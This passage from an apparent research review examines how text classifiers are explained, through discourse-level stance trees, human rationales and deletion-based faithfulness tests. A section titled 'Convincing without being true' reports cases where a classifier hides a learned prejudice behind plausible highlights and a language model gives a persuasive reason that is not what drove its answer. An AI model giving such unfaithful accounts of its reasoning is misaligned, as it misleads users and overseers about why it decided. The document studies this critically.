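Influential EDUs are easier to read than isolated words. On Allsides, one of those for the left was "when mainstream columnists start using words like aristocracy and kleptocracy". Devatine and colleagues call such explanations more self-sufficient than lists of words, but not all of them are. On C-POLITICS, the example for the left was "but trump complied", from which a reader can't tell what Trump complied with or why that would make an article left-wing. The "but" marks a contrast with a neighbouring EDU, which contains the missing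 information.

Devatine also used the method to explain the more accurate POLITICS classifier, on three articles about Trump's wish to reopen the American economy during the Covid pandemic. The classifier labelled all three correctly. In the *Washington Post* article, the highlights included a comparison with "a dystopian science fiction movie". In *The Hill*, they covered quotations and phrases such as "Biden said", and in *Breitbart News*, legal experts and the phrase "to impose the severe restrictions". The example illustrates well what EDUs add, because readers can see whether the writer is condemning, reporting or arguing about the law. But the three articles also differ in content, and a list of highlighted words from each might have led to the same interpretation.

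Only the link-based explanations include connections between EDUs, and these connections have no names. An explanation looks the same whether a link joins a claim to its evidence or a concession to the main point. In the thesis, Devatine therefore used a separate program to label each link with one of 21 RST relations. On Allsides, the influential relations included evidence and justification for the left and concession for the right. Devatine suggests that the left relies more on proof and that the right acknowledges opposing arguments, possibly to refute them.

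There is little reason to trust this interpretation. The program had an accuracy of 66.76% on pairs of EDUs that do have a discourse relation, but it has to name every learned link, and many of these may join EDUs that have no such relation. The political classifier never receives the names, so changing "evidence" to "concession" would not change its prediction. As with the connectives, the pattern did not reappear on C-POLITICS, where evidence and justification were missing from the left's list and concession was missing from the right's.

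Nobody outside the research team judged any of these explanations. The researchers did not measure agreement with human rationales because their datasets had no such annotations. Devatine concedes that explanations based on the learned tree are hard for people to interpret and do not yet show what the tree represents.

### From an RST parse to a stance tree

Saha and colleagues use a published theory of discourse, so the structure they show the reader has a meaning independent of the classifier. Their system joins a claim and an article into one text and runs an RST parser on it. It then converts the parse into a dependency tree, in which each node is a single EDU and supporting units are placed below the units they support. Units near the top should therefore be the most important to the writer.

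A stance classifier then takes the claim and one unit at a time as input and returns "pro" or "con" with a confidence between 0 and 1. Many units express no stance, so the system prunes those whose wording is too dissimilar from the claim. If a unit to be pruned has remaining children, one of them usually takes its place, but a nucleus with a satellite among its remaining children stays in the tree.

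The system handles phrases such as "I don't think" separately, because splitting a sentence into EDUs can cut them off from the clause they negate. It has a list of 54 phrases of agreement and 43 of disagreement. When it finds one, it removes the phrase and uses a grammatical parser to identify the clause the phrase applied to. If the phrase expresses disagreement, the system reverses that clause's stance.

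The researchers illustrate the procedure with the claim that capitalism is a better system than socialism. The claim itself is EDU 1, and the short article supporting it contains six more:

| EDU | Content | What the system does | Parent | Stance of the EDU alone | Stance after combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Socialism has some good points | Keeps it | 4 | Con, 0.77 | Con, 0.77 |
| 3 | "However, statistics have proven" | Prunes it | | | |
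| 4 | Countries are richer and more productive under capitalism | Keeps it | Root | Pro, 0.80 | Pro, 0.95 |
| 5 | "I don't think" | Removes it and reverses EDU 6 | | | |
| 6 | Capitalism can lead to unfair competition | Keeps it, with its stance reversed | 7 | Pro, 0.84 | Pro, 0.84 |
| 7 | Capitalism allows a free society | Keeps it | 4 | Pro, 0.79 | Pro, 0.95 |

The last column comes from Dempster's rule, part of a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The system works upwards from the bottom of the tree, combining each unit's own stance with those of its children. For two pieces of evidence with weights $m_1$ and $m_2$, the rule is

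$$m_{\{1,2\}}(A)=\frac{\sum_{B\cap C=A}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)}{1-K},\qquad K=\sum_{B\cap C=\varnothing}m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ stand for stances. The numerator adds up the weights of the combinations in which the two pieces of evidence agree on stance $A$. $K$ is the total weight of the contradictory combinations, which the rule discards before rescaling the rest to sum to 1.

EDU 7 is "pro" with 0.79, and its child, EDU 6, is "pro" with 0.84. To apply the rule, one has to decide what happens to the remaining 0.21 and 0.16. If they count as "con", both units are "pro" with weight 0.79 × 0.84 = 0.6636 and both are "con" with weight 0.21 × 0.16 = 0.0336. The contradictory combinations make up the other 0.3028. The combined weight for "pro" is then

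$$\frac{0.6636}{1-0.3028}=0.952$$

This matches the published figure of 0.95. Dempster and Shafer's theory also allows the remainder to count as evidence for neither side. The evidence would then not conflict, and the result would be 1 − 0.0336 = 0.966. The system evidently uses the simpler reading, since Saha and colleagues give the whole article final confidences of 0.95 for "pro" and 0.05 for "con". The same calculation for EDU 4 gives 0.96, slightly above the 0.95 in their diagram, perhaps because they cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

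### How much the tree contributes to the label

If the remainder counts as "con", Dempster's rule is equivalent to multiplying odds. The odds of "pro" are about 3.8 (0.79 to 0.21) for EDU 7 and 5.25 for EDU 6. Their product is about 19.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.952. The odds are 4 for EDU 4 and about 0.3 for EDU 2, so multiplying all four gives odds of about 23.6 for the whole article.

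If the system discarded the tree after pruning and combined EDUs 2, 4, 6 and 7 as an unordered list, it would reach the same label with the same confidence, because numbers can be multiplied in any order with the same result. The tree does show how the writer organised the argument, if the parser is right, but the positions of the remaining units do not affect the classifier's decision.

This creates a mismatch when the system shortens the explanation. It favours units near the root, so a reader who asked for one unit would see EDU 4. A faithful list of the evidence would start with EDU 6, which raised the odds more than any other unit but is at the bottom of the tree.

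Multiplying odds also treats every unit as independent evidence, but the sentences of an article are rarely independent. Ten sentences that each lean towards "pro" with a confidence of 0.6 would combine to 0.98, even if they all repeated the same point. However, the method worked slightly better than the alternatives the researchers tried. In one comparison, Dempster's rule reached a macro F1 of 0.76, against 0.74 for averaging confidences and 0.73 for a majority vote. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels, and its maximum is 1.

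Although the example uses EDUs, the main experiments use sentences. On a dataset of posts from an online debate site, the EDU version's macro F1 was 10% below that of the best existing classifier, and the treatment of agreement and disagreement made no overall difference. Saha and colleagues had suspected that EDUs are too short to express an argument, and did not test EDUs on other datasets. For political news, by contrast, EDUs improved accuracy. One likely reason is that the political classifier combines information from several EDUs before producing a label, while the stance classifier labels each unit without using its neighbours.

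The researchers describe their method as an addition that works with any stance classifier. They tried it with an existing one named MoLE on five datasets. MoLE reads the whole article, while the stance tree applies it to one sentence at a time:

| Dataset | MoLE alone | Stance tree without pruning | Stance tree with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for Debate (newspaper opinion pieces) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
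| Createdebate (short debate posts) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Fake News Challenge | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ARC | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| IAC | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Macro F1 changed little on four of the datasets and fell by 0.05 on the Fake News Challenge. Even when their scores are similar, the two systems may reach the same label for different reasons. The stance tree explains a new classifier made from many small predictions, not MoLE's decision on the whole article. As with HINT, a user who wants the explanation has to adopt the new classifier.

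### What people thought of the stance tree

Unlike the work on political news, the study by Saha and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the explanations. They used opinion pieces from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series in which contributors respond to a question. They chose 30 short articles (fewer than 16 sentences), 30 medium ones (16 to 20 sentences) and 30 long ones, all of which the system had labelled correctly both with and without pruning.

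Each question showed the claim, the article's stance and three explanations, one each from the stance tree, T5 (a general-purpose language model) and Matchsum (an extractive summariser, which selects sentences from the text). The researchers kept the explanations to similar lengths. Participants first had to answer at least four of five test questions correctly. They then rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it justified the stance (informativeness), how many different arguments it covered (coverage), how little it repeated itself (non-redundancy) and its overall quality.

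In the first survey, 72 people rated the unpruned stance tree. For short articles, they ranked Matchsum first more often on every measure except non-redundancy. The stance tree did relatively better on longer articles, matching Matchsum on overall quality for medium articles and on coverage for long ones.

The second survey used the pruned tree and 52 new participants, with about six ratings per question. The average scores were as follows:

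| Articles | Explanation | Informativeness | Coverage | Non-redundancy | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | T5 | 2.92 | 3.55 | 2.89 | 2.95 |
| Short | Matchsum | 3.25 | 3.83 | 3.09 | 3.26 |
| Short | Stance tree | 3.68 | 3.92 | 3.54 | 3.66 |
| Medium | T5 | 2.80 | 3.23 | 2.71 | 2.88 |
| Medium | Matchsum | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Medium | Stance tree | 3.80 | 3.63 | 3.62 | 3.76 |
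| Long | T5 | 2.76 | 3.37 | 2.66 | 2.29 |
| Long | Matchsum | 2.84 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| Long | Stance tree | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.35 | 3.60 |

The pruned tree had the highest average on every measure at every length. Its lead over Matchsum in overall quality grew from 0.40 for short articles to 0.78 for long ones, mainly because Matchsum's ratings dropped. This is encouraging for long texts, where word-level explanations are most cluttered.

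But the study did not include a word-level explanation. The researchers compared the stance tree with summarisers because existing methods for explaining stance either needed human annotations for training or marked only words and phrases, which they considered a different goal. The results therefore show that people preferred the stance tree to a summary, but not whether they would prefer it to highlighted words.

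The preference may also be due more to pruning than to discourse structure. Pruning keeps sentences that resemble the claim, while a general summariser picks sentences that represent the article. Since the participants wanted reasons for a stance on the claim, a program that picked the sentences most similar to it might also have done well. The unpruned tree, which kept the discourse structure but did not filter by similarity, did worse than Matchsum on short articles. A fair test would compare the pruned tree with the same sentences in a plain list.

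The presentation also differed, with the stance tree's sentences in an indented outline, each followed by "pro" or "con", and the summaries in unlabelled lists. T5 sometimes produced broken text, and one of its explanations ended mid-sentence. Both competing methods are several years old, and a current language model asked to extract an author's main arguments would be much harder to beat.

Participants never saw the articles, so they could judge whether an explanation sounded convincing but not whether it had left out the author's best argument. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this but say the comparison between systems should still hold, because an argument that all three missed would affect them equally. That does not cover an argument that only one system missed. Participants could notice the omission only if another explanation included the argument, and even then they could not tell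 whether it was important to the article.

The researchers found such omissions themselves. In an article arguing against the claim that crime can be ethically predicted, pruning removed the sentence about bias in the technology, apparently because its wording differed too much from the claim's. For this article, participants preferred Matchsum's explanation.

### Errors that come from the parser

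The explanation also failed for an article opposing the claim that anti-white bias is a problem. The author first concedes that some white applicants lose places because of diversity programmes, then argues that black Americans are still far worse off. The explanation included the concession but none of the main arguments against the claim. These arguments were missing even without pruning, so Saha and colleagues blame the discourse tree, which should have placed them closer to the root. A discourse-level explanation ought to be most useful for this kind of text, since the author's position depends on which part is the concession.

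Discourse parsing has improved since the tools in that study, which date from 2017 and 2018. *The DISRPT 2025 Shared Task on Elementary Discourse Unit Segmentation, Connective Detection* (Braud, Zeldes and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition covering 39 datasets in 16 languages. Entrants had to find EDU boundaries and discourse connectives, and classify the relation between two given units as one of 17 types.

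The table shows the best result for each task. RST-DT consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles. GENTLE contains English texts from unusual genres, such as poetry and legal writing, and was not available for training.

| Task | Average over datasets | RST-DT | GENTLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding EDUs, with sentence boundaries supplied (F1) | 91.6 | 97.2 | 94.1 |
| Finding EDUs in plain text (F1) | 87.4 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
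| Naming the relation (accuracy, %) | 71.2 | 73.1 | 68.3 |

For connectives, the best average F1 was 81.5 with sentence boundaries and 79.9 without. The competition limited each model to 4 billion parameters and required one model to handle all the datasets for a task, so larger models may do better.

Errors in finding EDUs are now a minor problem for English news. At the best system's error rate on the *Wall Street Journal* articles, a text with 58 EDUs would have about one missed boundary and two false ones. The political news classifier and the LIME variants that explain it need a discourse parser only to find EDUs.

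Naming relations is much less reliable. If errors were independent, a system with 73.1% accuracy would get three relations in a row right only 39% of the time. Even that assumes correct units and links, which the competition supplied. Some of the errors involve relations that people disagree about.

The stance tree depends on which units the parser links and which of them it treats as the nucleus, not on the names of the relations. Braud and colleagues tested neither, so their scores cannot show how often a current parser would put a concession above the main argument. The outline would not mark such an error either, because a misplaced sentence has the same indentation and the same "pro" or "con" label as a correctly placed one.

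## Explaining with human rationales

A person who reads an opinion piece can usually point to the passage that showed them its stance, without a parser or a theory of discourse. The reader decides how long that passage is, from one word to several sentences. Supporters of human rationales want to use such passages both as the model for explanations and as the standard for judging them. On this view, a good explanation of a classifier's decision marks the text that a person would have marked.

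Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, observe that researchers improve whatever a benchmark measures. Most benchmarks only measure whether the label is right, so a classifier can do well by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Schlegel and colleagues propose adding a harder task, in which the classifier must also reproduce the human rationale, as evidence that it chose the label for the right reasons. They expect that providing rationales will take annotators little extra effort, because annotators already look for a justification when they choose a label.

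Researchers use human rationales to score explanations, to train classifiers, and to evaluate the reasons that language models generate for their own answers.

### Scoring explanations by overlap

Overlap scores take little work and are repeatable, since people mark the texts once and a program does the rest. But they count shared words, so they can miss differences and similarities in meaning. Suppose an annotator marks "not worth the money" in a review. An explanation that marks "worth the money" has an intersection over union of 0.75, which counts as a match even though omitting "not" reverses the meaning. An explanation that marks "a complete waste" in the next sentence scores zero. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose overlap as a short-term measure until researchers can build scores from people's judgements of how useful an explanation is.

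*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) objects that using a single human reference treats one valid reading as the only one. Annotators do differ, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on rationales of only 0.49 and 0.62 for two hate-speech datasets.

A low score is also ambiguous, because either the classifier relied on words no person would choose or the explanation method missed the sensible words the classifier used. Overlap can therefore test a classifier's reasons only if we already know that the explanation is faithful.

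### Training for accuracy and plausibility together

Resck and colleagues use rationales to change the classifier itself, so that its explanations come closer to what people mark. Training a classifier means adjusting it to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Resck and colleagues add a contrastive rationale loss, which compares the human rationale with random selections of words from the same text. If $g(r)$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct label when it reads only the words in $r$, the loss for one text is

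$$-\ln\frac{e^{g(r_0)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{k}e^{g(r_j)}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the human rationale and $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the random selections. With two random selections, the loss is 1.10 if all three score the same. It falls to 0.41 if the rationale scores 2 and the others score 1 and 0. The classifier thus learns to respond more strongly to the marked words than to other words in the text. The combined objective is

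$$L=w_1L_{\text{label}}+w_2L_{\text{rationale}},\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

A larger $w_1$ favours accuracy and a larger $w_2$ favours plausibility. The researchers used a search procedure to find 30 classifiers on or near the Pareto frontier, where neither loss can fall without the other rising. They kept the search fast by training only the final classification layer.

Their main example is DistilBERT on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with human rationales. Trained on labels alone, it separated hate speech from ordinary posts with 84.8% accuracy. The most plausible of the 30 classifiers gained 1.1 points of AUPRC, measured on LIME explanations, and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. About half the explanations were already perfect, and the gain among the others was 3.3 points. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it leaves out the explanations whose scores could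 fall but not rise.

The table shows how the classifiers the researchers chose as good compromises differ from those trained on labels alone. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points, and the sign of sufficiency is reversed so that higher is better for every measure. TF-IDF is a logistic regression on weighted word counts.

| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
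|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | TF-IDF | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
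| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | TF-IDF | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Plausibility rose in all nine cases, but by less than 1.5 points in seven of them, and the only large gain came with a nine-point drop in accuracy. The researchers also picked these classifiers using test results, so some of the smallest gains may be luck. On film reviews, DistilBERT's relative gain of 4.4% implies that its AUPRC rose from about 11 to about 12 out of 100, so its explanations were still far from what people marked. Truncating the long reviews may have contributed to this mismatch.

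The gains in sufficiency are larger, but probably in part because the new loss trains the classifier to label fragments of text, which the sufficiency test also requires.

### Training the explanation itself

Resck and colleagues leave LIME as it is. Other methods train the very numbers that the user will see. In Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, these are the weights of a single attention head, one of the 144 units in BERT that each compute their own attention weights. If $a_i$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 for tokens in the human rationale and 0 for the rest, the loss for a hateful or offensive post of $n$ tokens is

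$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10. On the three-label version of HateXplain, the results were as follows, with sufficiency in its usual form, where lower is better:

| | Attention of ordinary BERT | Attention trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Matches by intersection over union (F1) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
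| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| AUPRC | 0.778 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The score for matching spans quadrupled, but AUPRC, which measures how the tokens are ranked without using a cut-off, fell slightly. The training therefore seems to have improved the selection of tokens at the cut-off more than their overall ranking. Faithfulness barely improved, as comprehensiveness got slightly worse and sufficiency got better.

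Muscato and colleagues compared this attention method with an earlier one that trains a model to predict hidden parts of the rationale before it learns the labels. On Portuguese comments about politicians, the attention method scored higher on span matches (0.716 against 0.447) and comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.158). On HateXplain, it also had far more span matches, but its comprehensiveness was lower. Greater overlap can therefore come with greater faithfulness, but doesn't guarantee it.

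Eilertsen and colleagues report that almost any head in layers 6 to 11 would have worked equally well. This is convenient, but one would also expect it if the trained head mainly served as a display while the rest of the network determined the label.

Training on rationales does not reliably make classifiers more accurate either. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this with four transformers on six datasets. BERT improved at recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, but results varied by task and model.

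### Short rationales in cancer reports

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in medicine. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, they trained classifiers to identify, from pathology reports, which of 69 organ sites a cancer began in. They had 87,252 training reports with 96,679 rationales by cancer-data specialists. A report averaged 594 words and a rationale 13.6, or about 4% of the text. About a third of the rationales had five words or fewer.

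They used Clinical Longformer, a transformer for long medical texts, and a version with an extra mechanism that attends to phrases. They trained each on different inputs and tested it on full reports:

| Training input | Accuracy, basic version | Macro F1, basic version | Accuracy, phrase version | Macro F1, phrase version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
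| Reports with a rationale removed | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Full reports and rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Full reports and 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Training on rationales alone lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points, while removing a rationale from each report had almost no effect. The marked words were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for training a good classifier. The removal reduced performance somewhat more on rare cancers, judging by the fall in macro F1, which counts every site equally.

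Part of the first result comes from the mismatch between training and testing. The classifier is trained on passages of about 14 words but tested on reports of several hundred, which may also mention the patient's history and other organs. A specialist who marks two words has already ruled out those other organs, but the rationale doesn't show this. Given this mismatch, 80% accuracy from 4% of the text suggests that the rationales are informative for their length.

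The second result does not prove that a classifier trained on full reports ignores the marked passage, because a classifier trained without the passage can learn to use other evidence. It does show that the rest of the report usually contains enough evidence for the same diagnosis. A short rationale is enough to justify a label to an informed reader, but it does not list everything in the text that supports the label. If a classifier draws on evidence throughout a report, a faithful explanation will overlap poorly with a 14-word rationale, and the low score will not indicate a fault in the explanation.

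The sample is also unusual, because specialists wrote rationales only for reports where they disagreed with the first diagnosis suggested by existing software.

Adding the rationales to the full reports improved accuracy a little, but adding the same number of new reports improved it more, so Metzner and colleagues recommend that annotators spend their time labelling new reports if the aim is accuracy. They see more promise in using rationales to make explanations plausible. When the classifier used attention to phrases, its attention fell on the specialists' words most often after training on reports and rationales together. Extra reports did about as well for attention to single tokens, but not for attention to phrases. Training on rationales alone gave the lowest overlap, perhaps because the classifier never had to find the important passage in a long text.

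### Asking a language model for its reasons

Language models can produce rationales without special training. Brandl and Eberle tested Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. For film reviews and news articles, they asked the model for a label and, if the label was correct, for the words or passages that supported it. The news articles came with definitions of signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. For claims about climate change, the model marked evidence for and against the claim in five statements from Wikipedia before judging it.

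The table gives the agreement between the models' choices and the human rationales as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. Each range covers all four models.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film-review sentences | 21 | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19 to 0.27 |
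| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was highest where a few keywords indicate the label, as "hours" does for overtime. Abuse of vulnerability has no such keywords, and the words people marked for it, such as "workers", appear throughout the collection. Text length cannot be the only cause of low agreement, since the climate texts are much shorter than the news articles but agreement on them was similarly low. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.36 on those texts, so Gemma3's 0.24 is less poor than it looks.

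These figures cover only correctly classified texts. They therefore say little about a model's explanations of its mistakes, which a user may need most.

Brandl and Eberle then masked the chosen words a few at a time and measured how much the correct answer's lead in probability over the alternative shrank. They did this for the reviews and the news articles, and compared the models' choices with human rationales, LRP, and the gradient multiplied by the input. Masking the models' own choices produced the steepest drop, especially over the first 5 to 10% of tokens. Masking the human rationales usually had a weaker effect. LRP did better than the gradient method but was worse at identifying the first few important tokens.

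The comparison with LRP is uneven. A list of chosen words has no order, so the researchers tested different maskings of the human and model choices and put the most damaging words first, while LRP's tokens kept the order of their own scores. When they masked the models' choices in random order, the drop was much smaller. LRP also gave high scores to formatting, including the special marker at the start of the prompt, which a network may need for processing but no reader would call evidence.

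The comparison between models and people is fairer because both lists received the same treatment. It also weakens the case for self-explanation, because the annotators knew nothing about how these models work, yet masking the words they chose lowered the probability too. A model could therefore do well on this test by picking words that a competent reader would connect with the answer, without access to how it reached that answer.

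Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that masking tests suit language models. A model may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word is masked, because it relies on what it learned in training. This is a particular concern for these film-review sentences, which Brandl and Eberle think were probably in the models' training data.

### Convincing without being true

The main objection to training with human rationales is that it rewards explanations for looking right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate the danger with a classifier in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor labels the text from those words alone. They imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

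Suppose "Iran" correlates with negative labels in the training data. People would not give "Iran" as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate human rationales learns not to pick it. But the selector still reads the whole review, so "Iran" can lead it to pass on "disappointed", and the predictor then outputs "negative". The highlight counts as faithful by the usual definition, since the predictor received nothing else, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label. Training on human rationales would have hidden a prejudice, and a reader would see an innocent mistake about one word. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue, because it trains the system to justify its decisions when users want to understand them.

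*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) extends the concern to language models, whose training on human feedback encourages human-like reasoning. In one example, a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It chooses option B, "plausible", because throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, it chooses B again, which now means "implausible", and gives a new reason about which players usually take throw-ins. Either reason might convince someone who saw it alone, but neither mentions the answer's position.

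The reasons people give have a similar weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. So an annotator's rationale may be a good argument for a label but not the reason the annotator chose it.

Resck and colleagues reply that they never adjust the explainer to convince anyone. Their loss contains no explanation. It changes how the classifier decides, and LIME then explains the changed classifier as it would any other. This answers the "Iran" example well, because if their classifier still depended on "Iran", LIME would delete the word in some of its altered copies of the text and could detect the effect.

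The reply does not cover methods that train attention weights and then display them, because that training does adjust the explanation. It also does not show that the classifier has stopped using bad reasons. The contrastive loss trains the classifier to respond to rationales in isolation, which it can do while still using other cues in the full text. Comprehensiveness fell in six of the nine cases, which is consistent with that, although most of the falls were small.

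Another response is to train for faithfulness as well, as *UNIREX* (2021) does alongside plausibility and accuracy. This helps only as far as the measures of faithfulness are sound. Jacovi and Goldberg would instead have the classifier label the full text first, and then have the selector look for words that produce the same label on their own. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) likewise trains its classifier on unaltered texts, so that the rationales cannot determine the label.

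Labelling the text before selecting words prevents the selection from influencing the label, but the explanation can still be incomplete. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative label, the selector may highlight it even when "Iran" made the classifier label the full review negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" and rerunning the classifier would reveal the problem, but only to someone who already suspected that word.

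## Whether higher-level explanations are faithful to the classifier

Explanations that use larger units are more faithful to the classifier only if its output depends on clauses, sentences or the links between them. Researchers usually check this with deletion tests, but these work best for comparing explanations made of the same units. When the units differ in size, the tests also measure how the classifier responds to text damaged by the deletions.

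### Equal deletions, unequal damage

In a 400-word article made up of 40 elementary discourse units (EDUs) of ten words each, deleting the top 10% removes 40 words whether the explanation ranks words or EDUs. But deleting 40 single words can leave up to 40 gaps and break almost every clause, while deleting four EDUs leaves at most four gaps and keeps the other 36 clauses intact. If deleting words lowers the classifier's predicted probability more, the word scores may better reflect what the classifier relies on, or the classifier may be reacting to the broken text.

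*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a classification by replacing the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training for this task, so BERT's output for it depends partly on the parameter values BERT started with. The attribution therefore mixes what BERT learned about the word with an arbitrary response to the placeholder. Training BERT on placeholders too would remove the problem, but would produce a different classifier from the one being explained.

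A fairer comparison gives each unit size its own random baseline: randomly chosen words for the word-level explanation and randomly chosen EDUs for the other. Invented figures for the 400-word article show how this can reverse a result:

| Fall in probability after deleting 10% of the text | Words | EDUs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked units | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Random units | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.17 |

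The word-level explanation has the larger raw effect, but deleting any 40 scattered words produces more than half of that effect. The EDU explanation improves more on chance. Devatine and colleagues compared all their units with a single set of random scores, so their deletion results for political news can't separate the quality of an explanation from the effect of its unit size.

Even with separate baselines, a search over words has more options than a search over EDUs. Each of the 91,390 ways to choose four of the 40 EDUs is also a way to choose 40 words, but most choices of 40 words do not form four EDUs. A perfect search over words would therefore do at least as well as a perfect search over EDUs. Larger units can still do better in practice because real methods try so few of the possible deletions. Such a result shows that the method found influential text more efficiently, which can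 happen even if the classifier does not process clauses as wholes.

Another option is to damage the text less. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. If a token's attribution is 0.8, each number is kept with a probability of 0.2 for comprehensiveness and 0.8 for sufficiency. No token disappears unless its score is extreme, but partly erased embeddings are also unlike those the classifier was trained on, so soft deletion still needs a random baseline for each unit size.

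### Comparisons with matched amounts of text

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) comes closest to a fair comparison. The researchers used BERT and BART to classify pairs of texts by whether one supports the other, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs are short sentences in one dataset and claims with evidence in the other. The researchers compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans, with one member of each pair from each text. They counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, selected the same number of tokens for the other explanations, and made a random baseline for each kind of unit.

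The 12 comparisons cover three attribution techniques with each classifier and dataset. Comprehensiveness was the share of labels that changed when the selected tokens were masked. On this measure, single tokens did best in seven comparisons, token pairs in five and span pairs in none. On sufficiency, span pairs did best in seven and single tokens in three.

Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in a span. Some of these words contribute nothing to the prediction, so they waste part of the allowance when the test removes text, but they make the selected text more coherent when the test keeps only that. Span pairs always beat their random baseline on comprehensiveness, so they identified something the classifiers used. They struggled to beat the baseline on sufficiency for claims with evidence, where the texts are longer.

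The span scores were also derived from token-pair scores. An algorithm grouped tokens that had strong pairwise scores, and each span pair received the average score of the token pairs inside it. Removing whole spans and measuring the effect might have ranked them differently, as it did for sentences in film reviews. The study therefore gives only limited evidence about clauses, and none about discourse relations within a single text.

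In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used a simpler deletion test. They gave eleven language models yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, removed one sentence or one word at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. They used squared correlation to measure how well one model's changes predicted another's. The median was 0.451 for sentences but 0.168 for words, although the models' predictions agreed equally well in both sets of tests, at about 0.72.

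This would be expected if different models rely on the same sentences but weight the words inside them differently. Controlling for the length of the deleted segment changed the sentence result by less than 0.05, so length alone does not explain that result. But prompts averaged about 146 words, and removing one word usually matters little, so small, erratic changes may make up more of the word scores than of the sentence scores. Shuffling the sentence attributions gave a baseline of 0.175. The word scores need their own shuffled baseline before one can say how much of the gap comes from using words instead of sentences.

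Agreement between models is a poor measure of faithfulness. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention weights agreed very closely across the models whose internals they could inspect, with a median of 0.904 for sentences, but they explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the effects of deleting those sentences.

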